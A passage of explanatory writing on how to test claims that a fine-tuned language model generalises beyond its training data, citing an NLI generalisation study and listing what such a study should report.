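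A single control isn't enough for a broad claim, because models can do well on one outside test and fail another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned models from two families on 128 sentence pairs from SNLI. They tested them on seven other datasets for the same task, using a two-way choice in which guessing scores 50%. These are three of the results for the largest models:

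| Model | MNLI | SciTail | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 86.0 | 76.8 | 49.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 84.1 | 60.7 | 69.6 |

With SciTail as the only control, OPT would seem to generalise much better. With PAWS, it would seem not to generalise at all.

Boglioni and colleagues also checked whether progress on one outside dataset went with progress on another during training. Both usually improve as the model gets better at SNLI itself, so they first predicted each outside score from the SNLI score and kept only the remainder:

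e = outside score − outside score predicted from the SNLI score

They then correlated these remainders between pairs of datasets. The correlation was positive for some pairs and negative for others, and its sign for a given pair could differ between models. They found no pair of datasets that could reliably substitute for each other, though they tested only this kind of sentence task and models of up to about 32 billion parameters.

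### What a study would have to report

To claim generalisation outside the training distribution, a study needs to report more than a higher score on its least similar items:

- **How it measured distance.** The report should name the embedding model, the text it embedded and the cutoff, and repeat the result with a second score. It should also say whether the pretraining data was available to search.
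- **A search for duplicates in content.** *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact matching, a search for near-copies and a judgment of meaning. A cosine alone would not replace the last step.
- **Scores before and after fine-tuning on every split.** These should come with the number of items, paired margins and results from several training runs. The report should also give the difficulty of each split.
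- **A second way of reading the answers.** Stored outputs are enough for this, so it requires no new training. The base model should also get a prompt that explains the expected format.
- **A copying baseline.** Its score should appear beside the model's on every split.
- **Several control benchmarks.** Their makers should have worked independently of the training data and the main test. The base model should score well above chance on each but leave room for improvement, and each needs enough items to detect a gain of the size claimed.
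- **Which kind of change the model handled.** A new subject, source, format, task and labelling rule are separate changes, and success with one is not evidence of success with the others. If the seller wants to claim that the model can follow a new routing rule, the test must include complaints whose correct department has changed.
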